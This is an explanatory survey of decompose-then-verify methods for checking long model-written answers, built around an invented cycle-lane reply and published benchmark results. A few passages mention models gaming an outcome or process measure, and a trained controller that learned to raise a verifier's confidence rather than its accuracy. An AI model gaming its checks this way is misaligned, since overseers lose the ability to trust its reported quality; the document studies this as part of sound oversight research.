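# Checking open-ended reasoning by splitting it into atomic claims

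## Why split an answer into claims

Decompose-then-verify is a procedure for judging a long text, usually one written by a language model. A person or program splits the text into atomic claims (short statements that each carry one piece of information), checks each claim separately, and combines the results into a verdict on the whole text. Researchers use it mostly to measure how much of a model's output the evidence supports. It is also relevant to the broader AI safety problem of how to supervise a system when nobody has the correct answers to check its work against.

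### Answers without an answer key

Some work can be judged by its result alone. A teacher can compare a sum with the answer sheet, and a programmer can run a program against its tests. No such check exists for a research report on whether iron supplements help, or for an argument that a city should change its transport policy. Ought (2022), a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, listed multi-decade forecasting, policy and institutional planning as tasks of this kind, and described gathering outcome data for them as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Anyone deciding whether to accept such an answer, or whether to reward a model for it, has little besides the reasoning to judge.

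In language model training, outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process feedback for the rest.

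Even when a result can be checked, a correct one is only weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Uesato and colleagues trained one model only on whether its final answers to school word problems were right, and another to imitate human-written solutions. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). But among the problems with correct answers, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the solutions from the model trained on answers, compared with 11.4% from the model trained to imitate. These two figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. In one of the faulty solutions, a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", but the total is still correct.

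Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found something similar with the reinforcement learning that is now standard for reasoning models. They trained an open model of 3 billion parameters, far below the frontier, on 40 tasks and rewarded it only for the outcome. On 17 of the tasks, training made a second model shown only the written reasoning less likely to reach the answer it gave when also shown the question. On the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, however, the reasoning did reliably improve.

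*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that step-level feedback helps. People marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. A model trained on those marks then picked the best solution to each test problem from a large pool. Its picks were right on 78.2% of the problems, beating those of a model trained only on final answers. The researchers could measure this success only because the problems had answers to grade against, and they expected more complex domains to lack easy-to-check answers. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated reasoning errors, still treats it as an open question how far models trained on step labels in mathematics generalise to other subjects.

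Uesato and colleagues caution that a written line of reasoning need not match the computation that produced the answer. Claim-by-claim checking therefore evaluates only the written argument.

### How the procedure works

Take an invented example. Someone asks a model whether a town's new cycle lanes have made cycling safer, and the model replies:

> The town opened 12 km of cycle lanes in January 2023. Injuries to cyclists fell from 50 in 2022 to 40 in 2023, a drop of 25%. The mayor was re-elected in 2021. The lanes have made cycling safer.

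Suppose the town's records confirm the opening of the lanes, both injury counts and the election. The percentage is still wrong, since a fall from 50 to 40 is 20%. The reply also omits that cycle trips fell from 1,000,000 in 2022 to 700,000 in 2023, so injuries per 100,000 trips rose from 5.0 to about 5.7. On these figures, each bicycle trip was riskier after the lanes opened, although with counts this small, chance could explain the change.

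A decompose-then-verify system starts by extracting the claims. The sentence on injuries holds at least three of them: the count for 2022, the count for 2023 and the percentage. The system then rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text, which researchers call decontextualization. "The lanes", for instance, becomes "the cycle lanes that the town opened in January 2023". A verifier, which may be a model, a software tool or a person, gives a verdict on each rewritten claim, and a rule combines the verdicts. For the cycle-lane reply the result might look like this:

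| Claim, after rewriting | What the verifier consults | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The town opened 12 km of cycle lanes in January 2023. | Town records | Supported |
| The town had 50 injuries to cyclists in 2022. | Injury records | Supported |
| The town had 40 injuries to cyclists in 2023. | Injury records | Supported |
| Injuries to cyclists in the town fell by 25% from 2022 to 2023. | The two counts | Wrong (20%) |
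| The town's mayor was re-elected in 2021. | Election records | Supported |
| The cycle lanes that the town opened in January 2023 have made cycling there safer. | The other claims | Does not follow |

Scoring by the share of claims that pass gives this reply four out of six, or 67%. A stricter rule rejects the whole reply if any claim fails.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) calls this pipeline the dominant framework for checking long model-written text and lists what a good split requires. Each claim should be something evidence could show to be true or false. It should follow from the original sentence with nothing added, make sense on its own, and be a size the verifier can handle. Together the claims should capture every checkable fact in the sentence. Magomere and colleagues developed their method because, by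 their account, no earlier one meets all these conditions at once.

### Where the parts came from

Splitting a text into claims goes back to research on summaries. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* proposed a way to score a summary when no single best summary exists. Judges had usually estimated what percentage of one passage's meaning another passage covered, but earlier research had found that they agreed with their own previous verdicts only 82% of the time. Nenkova and Passonneau instead broke several human-written summaries into content units no bigger than a clause, and weighted each unit by the number of summaries that contained it. For example, four summaries reported that two Libyans stood accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit got a weight of 4, while the year of the indictment appeared in three and got a weight of 3. A new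 summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

Some of the later difficulties already appear in this work. The three summaries shared only the words "in 1991", so the annotators had to write a label saying what had happened that year. Nenkova and Passonneau also noticed that related units tended to depend on one another, but they treated the units as independent so that they could measure annotator agreement rigorously. Their method used the human summaries as a kind of answer key to measure whether a summary contained what people thought worth including, but it did not test whether that content was true.

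Automated fact verification checks claims against evidence. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014) gave an early definition of the task and a dataset of 106 claims. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) scaled this up to 185,445 short claims, which annotators labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information either way. Its baseline system searched for relevant documents, selected sentences from them, and judged the claim against those sentences.

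*FEVER* required annotators to judge each claim only by the sentences they had selected, without using their own knowledge of the world. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer therefore did not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. A verdict of "supported" means that a given body of evidence bears the claim out, not that the claim is true. The evidence may be mistaken, and a true claim may have no evidence in the collection. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) combined splitting and checking for text written by language models.

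### Evidence for a claim and grounds for a step

"Checking" a claim can mean asking whether evidence outside the answer supports it, or whether it follows from its premises, the statements the answer bases it on. Thorne and colleagues draw a related distinction between fact verification, where the system has to find the relevant passages, and entailment tests, where it is given the passage. Strictly, premises entail a statement if it must be true whenever they are. Language-inference models use a looser sense, in which premises entail a statement if a reader would accept that it follows from them.

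A claim can pass one check and fail the other. If the model had invented both injury counts, a drop of 20% would still follow from them. The last sentence of the reply has the opposite problem. The records confirm the injury counts and the opening date, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because injuries could have fallen by chance or because fewer people cycled.

Recent evaluations of "deep research" systems, which search for material and write long reports with citations, focus much of their claim-level checking on evidence. *DR³-Eval* (2026) computes the share of claim-source pairs in which the source supports the claim, but leaves logical rigour to a model that grades the whole report against a rubric. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim against its cited source as fully supported (1), partly supported (0) or unsupported (−1). But a cited source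 can be wrong, and some claims have no citation. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) therefore uses an agent that picks out statements about things like numbers, dates and people and looks for evidence on each, cited or not. These checks would work well for the opening date and the injury counts in the cycle-lane reply, but they wouldn't establish whether those counts justify the conclusion. Using a model to grade the whole report brings back the reliance on an overall impression that splitting was meant to avoid.

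Even the question about evidence is difficult for specialists. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested PhD-level specialists on verifiable claims, withholding the correct verdicts. Working unaided, the specialists got 60.8% right. Over four rounds in which experts acted as auditors instead of labelling claims once, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A single expert pass is therefore an unreliable standard for grading an automatic verifier, even when the report has already been split into claims.

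### The argument for relying on the procedure

Suppose that a supervisor runs the procedure on an answer and everything passes. Accepting the answer on that basis depends on six premises:

1. An answer can be split into claims without loss.
2. Each claim can be understood and judged alone.
3. A reliable check exists for each claim and each step.
4. The verdicts can be combined into a verdict on the whole.
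5. Nothing that matters lies outside the claims.
6. The check still works when the writer is trained on it or knows more than the judge.

Finding an error in an answer requires fewer premises than accepting the answer. If a verifier correctly reports that going from 50 to 40 is not a 25% drop, the reply contains an error, regardless of what the split left out or how the verdicts are combined. This requires premises (2) and (3) to hold for a single claim. Accepting the answer requires all six premises, because if any one fails, a bad answer could pass with every claim marked as sound.

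Examples from mathematics can make an answer's premises look more reliable than they are. Lightman and colleagues observe that without an easy-to-check final answer, checking whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. That is reasonable for a worked solution, where everything the result depends on should be on the page, but it doesn't suit the cycle-lane reply. If someone corrected the percentage, every factual statement in the reply would pass, yet the reply would still omit the number of trips. Someone strictly checking the last step might object that raw injury counts can't settle whether cycling is safer, but they would have to look outside the reply to learn that trips had fallen by 30%.

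Premise (6) matters most for AI safety, and the mathematics experiments provide less evidence about it than one might think. Ought argued that systems trained on outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game the outcome measure, and that judging the process avoids this. But a model could also learn to satisfy the measure used to judge its process. Lightman and colleagues used their step-checker only to choose among solutions from a fixed model, and deliberately did not train that model against it. Uesato and colleagues point out that process feedback tends to require more human understanding of the task than outcome feedback does. This could be a problem when the writer knows more than its judge. For example, a judge who has never seen the trip figures may not know to ask for them.

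## What counts as one claim

The first premise of decompose-then-verify is that an answer can be split into claims without loss. The word "atomic" suggests claims too small to divide, but researchers have defined this smallest unit in several ways, which give different counts for the same sentence. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition contentious.

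### Definitions of an atomic claim

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, give a numerical measure. They define a piece of atomic information as an utterance that conveys a single nontrivial fact, and measure the size of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of pieces of atomic information)

A claim with one piece scores 0, a claim with two scores 1 and a claim with four scores 2, so a higher score means a coarser claim. The injury sentence in the cycle-lane reply scores about 1.6 if its two counts and its percentage are one piece each.

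The formula doesn't specify where one piece ends and the next begins. Lu and colleagues set level 0 using short facts that human annotators had approved for an earlier dataset, so level 0 means whatever those annotators took to be one fact. They merged these facts in pairs to build larger claims, and split them further to get level −1, where claims are partly empty. For example, they split "The String is a collection of poetry" into "String exists", "String is a collection" and so on.

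Another test, from the practitioner khaledea's blog post *Atomic claims as an evaluation primitive*, is that an atomic claim should correspond to a single yes-or-no question. "Did the town open 12 km of cycle lanes in January 2023?" is one such question, but so are "Did the town open any cycle lanes?" and "Are they 12 km long?". Putting "Is it true that" in front of a statement of any length also turns it into one yes-or-no question. khaledea adds that a statement isn't atomic if checking it takes several distinct questions, but then someone has to decide which questions are distinct.

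Definitions based on logical structure are stricter. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) combines the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that an atomic fact is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a linguistic approach that treats events as individuals too. On this analysis, the opening of the lanes is an event, and the sentence about it contains several claims: the town carried it out, lanes were what opened, and it happened in January 2023. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly allows only one relation between a subject and an object per claim, so a sentence giving both the date and the place of an organisation's founding is not atomic.

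The unit still depends on what counts as an individual. January 2023 could be one individual (a date) or two (a month and a year). When Wanner and colleagues tried six splitting methods on a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death on April 29, 1980, none separated the month, day and year, not even the one they had designed to split as finely as possible.

A grammatical rule at least gives the same result every time. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses a parser to flag a claim as non-atomic if it contains an adverbial clause or certain other kinds of clause with their own subject. The sentence about the lanes opening has only one clause, so it would pass as a single claim.

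### How the count changes the score

The split shown earlier turned the four sentences of the cycle-lane reply into six claims. A finer split could turn the first sentence alone into "The town opened cycle lanes", "The lanes are 12 km long", "The lanes opened in January" and "The lanes opened in 2023". It could also use separate claims for the fall in injuries and its size, and for the mayor's re-election and its date. Each cell below gives the number of claims that pass and the total.

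| Part of the reply | One claim per sentence | Six claims | Finer split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the lanes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Injuries | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Mayor's re-election | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Lanes made cycling safer | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Whole reply | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The reply and the records stay the same, but the score rises from 50% to 82% because the true parts happen to split into more claims than the false ones. Rejecting the reply if any claim fails would give the same verdict in all three columns.

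Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on real text. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, split them into claims using six methods, and calculated FActScore, the percentage of claims that a knowledge source (here Wikipedia) supports. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, depending on the method. The five methods that prompted a language model to split the text gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The sixth, which extracted claims from a grammatical parse, gave 24.1%.

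Wanner and colleagues rightly concluded that the score is sensitive to the splitting method, but the number of claims explains little of that sensitivity here. The coarsest and finest prompted methods both scored 33.0%, although the finest produced more than twice as many claims. The parser's low score probably has more to do with bad claims. The original sentences supported only 86% of the claims it extracted, and one of its claims was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The choice of method could also change which model looked best. GPT-4 came first with all five prompted methods but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B.

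### Sentences that resist splitting

A split loses nothing if the original sentence entails every claim and the claims together entail the original sentence. This is easy when the sentence is several statements joined by "and". Sentences with words like "if" and "most" have a different structure, as these invented examples about the town show.

| Sentence | Faithful split | Unfaithful split |
|---|---|---|
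| If the town adds more lanes, injuries will fall and cycling will grow. | If the town adds more lanes, injuries will fall. / If the town adds more lanes, cycling will grow. | The town will add more lanes. / Injuries will fall. / Cycling will grow. |
| Injuries fell because the lanes opened. | Injuries fell. / The lanes opened. / The opening of the lanes caused the fall in injuries. | Injuries fell. / The lanes opened. |
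| The town has fewer injuries and more cyclists than its neighbour. | The town has fewer injuries than its neighbour. / The town has more cyclists than its neighbour. | The town has few injuries. / The town has many cyclists. |
| Most of the injured cyclists were young and wore helmets. | Leave the sentence whole. | Most of the injured cyclists were young. / Most of the injured cyclists wore helmets. |
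| The town did not both widen the road and lower the speed limit. | Leave the sentence whole. | The town did not widen the road. / The town did not lower the speed limit. |
| The mayor said that the lanes are safe and popular. | The mayor said that the lanes are safe. / The mayor said that the lanes are popular. | The lanes are safe. / The lanes are popular. |

The two claims split from the "most" sentence both follow from it, but together they don't imply it. Of 40 injured cyclists, 24 could be young and 24 could have worn helmets with only 8 in both groups. Splitting "not both" produces claims that are too strong, because the town may have done one of the two things. Dropping "the mayor said" makes the verifier check whether the mayor was right instead of what the mayor said, so an answer that reports the mayor accurately could fail because the mayor was wrong.

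A faithful split of a sentence with "because" has to include the causal link as a claim, but that claim already contains the other two. If injuries did not fall, two of the three claims are false, so one mistake counts twice. Mitra and colleagues warn that repeating one false claim can shift a verdict from "mostly correct" to more than half wrong.

Real splitters make these mistakes. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a forecast that sales will reach 30 million if growth in 2024 matches growth in 2023. A splitter might extract the claim that growth in the two years is the same. The rule in *CREDENCE* could encourage such errors because it flags adverbial clauses, and clauses beginning with "if" or "because" are usually adverbial. Magomere and colleagues instead tell their model to list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, comparison, negation and attribution, before it extracts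 claims, and to preserve those relations.

### Measuring the quality of a split

Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore, which counts how many claims per passage are supported by the sentences they came from. Their Russell-inspired method scored 42.3, while the coarsest method scored 20.0. They treated a higher count as a sign of a finer and more complete split, but Huang (2025) pointed out in *DecMetrics* that a splitter could raise the count by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly.

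Huang's alternative measures completeness, correctness, and repetition. Completeness is the probability, according to a language-inference model, that the claims together cover the original. Correctness is the share of claims that the original supports. Semantic entropy measures repetition by grouping claims that overlap in meaning and computing −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four unrelated claims score about 1.39 (using natural logarithms), and adding four paraphrases of one of them lowers the score to about 1.07. A splitter that returned the original text unsplit would score well on completeness and correctness but zero on entropy.

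This fixes the paraphrase problem, but entropy still rises with every additional distinct claim, so it favours the finest split available. Huang's inference model is also hard to trust on other kinds of data. It was right on 99.1% of test examples made the same way as its training data, but on only 72.0% of MultiNLI, a standard language-inference dataset.

Mitra and colleagues had people correct model-written splits of 733 complex claims, and also compared automatic ratings of splits with human ones. For atomicity, a language model's ratings correlated at about 0.4 with the human ratings, and a statistical measure correlated at almost 0.6. For whether a claim had enough context to be clear, the language model's correlation was no higher than 0.14. Mitra and colleagues attribute these modest correlations partly to how subjective the judgements are.

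### When splitting helps the verifier

A faithful split can still make the final verdict less accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared checking a text whole with splitting it first, using three splitting methods. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, FActScore's splitter aims for the smallest facts, and WiCE's usually produces a number of claims between the other two. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50%.

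| Text and verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, the weaker verifier (AlignScore) gained about two points from the finest split, while the stronger one (MiniCheck) lost nine. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Suppose a verifier's accuracy is A(k) on a text of complexity k. Splitting lowers the complexity from k_o to k_d, but every extra claim needs its own search for evidence, and the splitter can make mistakes too. Splitting therefore pays off only if

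A(k_d) × (1 − E) > A(k_o) × (1 − e)

where e is the chance of a retrieval error on the whole text, and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches. To take invented numbers, let e be 5% and E be 15%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on the pieces goes from 0.57 to 0.68 overall. A strong one that improves from 85% to 88% drops from 0.81 to 0.75.

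Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms, so the formula is an untested explanation that fits the results. Their evidence that splitting helps more with longer texts is also weak. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before, and splitting then raised MiniCheck's accuracy from 55.5% to at most 56.5%. But they kept the original labels without checking whether the added sentences were supported. A more controlled test combined one to nine claims from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o divide each combination into a fixed number of pieces. Results were best when there were no more pieces than original claims.

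They sorted the errors that splitting introduces into four types: omitted context (including lost causal or comparative links), ambiguity, over-splitting and altered meaning. FActScore's splitter tended to over-split, and VeriScore's tended to omit context. Giving a model a description of the errors and having it revise the split repaired some of the damage. Accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splitter and GPT-4o-mini as verifier.

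If the best claim size depends on the verifier, one option is to fit the splitter to the verifier. Lu and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter verifier with access to retrieved evidence was most confident at atomicity 0, while a smaller fine-tuned verifier was most confident at atomicity 2. They trained a small controller to decide whether to keep dividing a claim, rewarding it when the verifier's confidence rose. The reported accuracy gain of 12 percentage points applies only to claims from Perplexity's search assistant. Lu and colleagues describe the improvement on ChatGPT claims as negligible, but some of their results there are much worse. At atomicity 2, with retrieval, their method had the highest confidence of the five they compared but the lowest accuracy (65.2%, with the others between 80.9% and 88.7%). The controller had learned to produce claims that raised the verifier's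 confidence, whether or not the verifier judged them correctly.

Magomere and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter splitter on examples written by a 405-billion-parameter model. They then used reinforcement learning with a different reward, which depended on whether the verifier reached correct verdicts and whether the claims met a quality checklist and followed a required format. Over six test settings, the splitter averaged 71.75% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each verdict. This was 5.84 points higher than Lu and colleagues' method. The splitter produced an average of 8.14 claims per text, compared with 1.66 for Lu and colleagues' method and 22.92 for FActScore's. However, it scored only 1.99 points higher than a model of the same size simply prompted with VeriScore's instructions, and Magomere and colleagues used the same verifier for training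 and testing.

Even a well-sized claim needs evidence that matches it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found large gains from splitting when each claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. When the evidence matched only the whole statement or the verdicts were noisy, the gains shrank or turned into losses.

### How far the first premise holds

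The 2024 experiments used splitters built on models like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and more recent results look better. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 split passages. Eleven had a problem, most often a slight shift in meaning, and none left out or invented anything. Correcting the flawed splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) handles claims that lose meaning on their own by checking them again with the full original statement as context.

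Premise (1) is trivially true if a claim can be any size, because the whole answer can then count as one claim and nothing is lost. For the procedure to work, the pieces must be small enough to check and together preserve the meaning of the original. Current splitters seem to come close to this for dates, counts and places, at least within a single passage, though the order and arrangement of claims can also carry meaning. Even then, the resulting percentage can only be compared with percentages from the same splitter.

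The premise that splitting makes an answer easier to check is weakest for the answer's reasoning, which often has to be split less to preserve its meaning. For example, if a reply concludes that "the lanes have made cycling safer", that remains one causal claim however finely the rest of the reply is split, so splitting does little to make the main conclusion easier to check.

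## Making a claim checkable on its own

Premise (2), that each claim can be understood and judged alone, holds only if each claim is verifiable and keeps its meaning without the rest of the answer. Many sentences in ordinary answers fail at least one of these conditions.

### Claims that evidence could settle

All of these invented sentences could appear in a longer reply about the town's cycle lanes, but only some of them state facts.

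| Sentence | Type | What a verifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| The town opened 12 km of cycle lanes in January 2023. | Factual claim | The whole sentence |
| The lanes are ugly. | Opinion | Nothing |
| Other towns should build lanes too. | Advice | Nothing |
| Fewer than 30 cyclists will be injured in 2030. | Prediction | Nothing until 2031 |
| The lanes are a triumph of modern planning. | Vague praise | Nothing |
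| The 12 km of lanes show how much the town values cyclists. | Fact with an interpretation | That the lanes are 12 km long |

The prediction becomes checkable in time because it has a date and a number. "Injuries could fall further" would be compatible with any outcome.

FActScore treats every statement in a text as a claim to check. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that this can penalise a writer unfairly. No source will support an analogy like "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" (betacyanin is a plant pigment), so it lowers the score. Adding four opinions to a reply with four supported claims would reduce its score from 100% to 50% without introducing any factual errors.

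VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details that identify it, such as time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." counts as one claim, although stricter definitions of an atomic claim would split it. A language model processes the text one sentence at a time. It also receives the question, up to three earlier sentences and up to one later sentence, which it uses to replace pronouns and fill in missing names. It skips advice, fiction and opinion, and if a sentence contains nothing else, it outputs that there is no verifiable claim. VeriScore found 2.31 claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, and 0.03 in GPT-4's short stories.

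Song and colleagues found several faults in earlier extractors. FActScore leaves pronouns in place, as in "His notable film credits include The Game." SAFE, a later system that checks claims with Google Search, reuses FActScore's splitting prompt. It then rewrites each claim to resolve vague references and discards claims that seem irrelevant. On five texts, the discarding step removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also produced claims that nobody needs to check ("3.2 is a number") and claims that a stranger couldn't check ("My grandpa assembled a TV"). The TV claim is either true or false, but a stranger lacks the evidence to check it, so whether a claim is verifiable depends partly on what evidence the verifier can get.

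Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. The comparison didn't measure how much checkable content VeriScore leaves out, and a later test found that it leaves out a lot.

People also disagree about what counts as verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had annotators mark which sentences in a chatbot's answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 after two rounds of practice and discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some claims don't include enough information about the people or things they name for a reader to tell whether they are verifiable. *ContextClaim* (2026) therefore looks up background on those people or things before judging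 whether the claim is verifiable.

Dropping unverifiable sentences makes the score fairer, but it's a serious limitation for questions that have no answer key. People who ask about policy or the future usually want advice or a prediction. If the reply recommends that other towns build lanes, an extractor like VeriScore would check the facts around the recommendation but not the recommendation itself.

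### What a claim loses outside its text

Suppose the reply had said, "The town's total number of cyclist injuries was 50 in 2022. It fell by a fifth in 2023." A splitter might extract "It fell by a fifth" from the second sentence. That claim is correct in context, but on its own it could mean many other things. Suppose also that the town had 40 cyclist injuries in 2021, and that injuries to all road users fell from 200 in 2022 to 190 in 2023.

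| What is missing | A reading that the words still allow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What "it" refers to | The number of cycle trips in the town fell by a fifth from 2022 to 2023. | Wrong (fell by 30%) |
| Dates | Cyclist injuries in the town fell by a fifth from 2021 to 2023. | Wrong (no change) |
| Scope | Injuries to all road users in the town fell by a fifth from 2022 to 2023. | Wrong (fell by 5%) |
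| Qualifier ("total number") | Cyclist injuries per trip in the town fell by a fifth from 2022 to 2023. | Wrong (rose by 14%) |
| Nothing | The total number of cyclist injuries in the town fell by a fifth from 2022 to 2023. | Supported |

Missing context can also make a false claim pass. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor." The verifier accepted this claim, presumably because Perry did star in a sitcom, but rejected it once a rewrite named the sitcom as "The Matt Payne Show".

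Wanner and colleagues checked each claim in model-written biographies before and after rewriting it to stand on its own. About 19% of the verdicts changed, mostly from false to true, and the average share of supported claims rose from 35.9% to 47.7%. Nearly half of the changes from false to true involved replacing a pronoun. However, the study did not measure how often the new verdicts were right. The verifier was also a small model, with 7 billion parameters. Its prompt already named the subject of the biography, so a stronger model might have handled "he" and "she" better.

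### How much context to add

The obvious remedy is to add context to each claim, but every addition is something else that the verifier has to confirm. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, set two criteria for a good rewrite. Read alone, it must mean what the claim meant in the original answer, which they call decontextuality. It should also add as little as possible, which they call minimality. Among the rewrites M that preserve the meaning, they choose

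m* = argmax |E(m)|, for m in M

where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support rewrite m. The best rewrite is therefore the one that the most documents support. For a claim about Ann Jansson, "the Swedish footballer" may be enough to distinguish her from others with the same name. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her too, but few documents about her would confirm both.

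Gunjal and Durrett measured how often rewrites add too much by applying two existing rewriting prompts to 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. They looked for rewrites that had picked up a second fact from the same answer, then had a model write an article that supported everything except that fact. For example, the claim that a Blackpink album came out in 2018 might become a claim that the compilation album came out in 2018. If the article never calls it a compilation, the rewritten claim fails even though the date is right. After manually excluding additions that the claims needed, they found this problem in 1.7% of cases with SAFE's cautious prompt and 9.6% with a simpler one. Their own method, which these rates don't cover, first asks a model whether it knows of several people or things with the same name, then adds a detail such as a profession to tell them apart.

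They tested that method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
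| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular Facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three rewrites helped, and the simple prompt had the best overall accuracy. The evidence for Molecular Facts comes more from a manual review of 25 claims, in which 52% of its rewrites had about the right amount of context. SAFE's prompt left 76% of the claims ambiguous, while the simple prompt added too much context to 56%. The sample is small, and even with Molecular Facts the verifier handled fewer than four in ten unsupported claims correctly.

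Rewriting can also spread one error across several claims. Wanner and colleagues describe an invented biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting the sentence gives three claims, that he was a director, that he worked in 1930s cinema, and that he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is wrong. After rewriting, all three claims mention the 1930s, so all three fail the check.

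Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve this. Huang treats rewriting as a clean-up step after splitting, whereas Magomere and colleagues have their model rewrite the sentence first. If rewriting comes first, splitting can turn background facts like "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" into separate claims for sentence after sentence, which inflates the score. Splitting can also remove the context that the rewrite just added.

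DnDScore instead gives the verifier both versions, but the verifier judges only the short claim and uses the rewritten one as context. In a biography of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the rewrite gave him another wrestler's real name. The rewritten claim that he began his wrestling career failed because of the name, but DnDScore accepted the short claim. On the same biographies, the average score ranged from 33.0% with bare claims to 61.5% with DnDScore and rewriting first. Without human verdicts, it's hard to say which figure is closest to the truth.

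### Ambiguous sentences and Claimify

Unlike the extractors described so far, Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify allows for the possibility that a sentence's right meaning can't be recovered. It first removes unverifiable content, so "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second" becomes a claim about the 600 rotations. Next it looks for ambiguity, either in what a word refers to or in the grammar. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both fields or that each benefited in one. If readers would probably agree on one reading given the question and surrounding text, Claimify keeps that reading. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, even any clear parts. Finally, it splits what remains into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has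 called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The check in *TriQua* (2026) fails a vague claim if the source text could have supplied the missing context, but passes it if the source was just as vague. This has the advantage of keeping the vague statement among the claims, whereas Claimify's rule doesn't lower a writer's score for being ambiguous.

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests for an extractor: entailment by the source text, coverage (whether the claims include the verifiable information and leave out the rest) and decontextualization. The decontextualization test compares each claim with a version that has as much context as possible. Each version gets its own web search and verdict, and missing context is a problem mainly if the verdicts differ. By this test, "the court" needs no explanation in a claim about halting the Florida recount, because only one court fits. Metropolitansky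 and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD (the prompt from the DnDScore work that splits and rewrites in one step), running all four on GPT-4o.

| Extractor | Claims entailed | Verifiable information covered | Unverifiable information left out | Passed the context test (Google Search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
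| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

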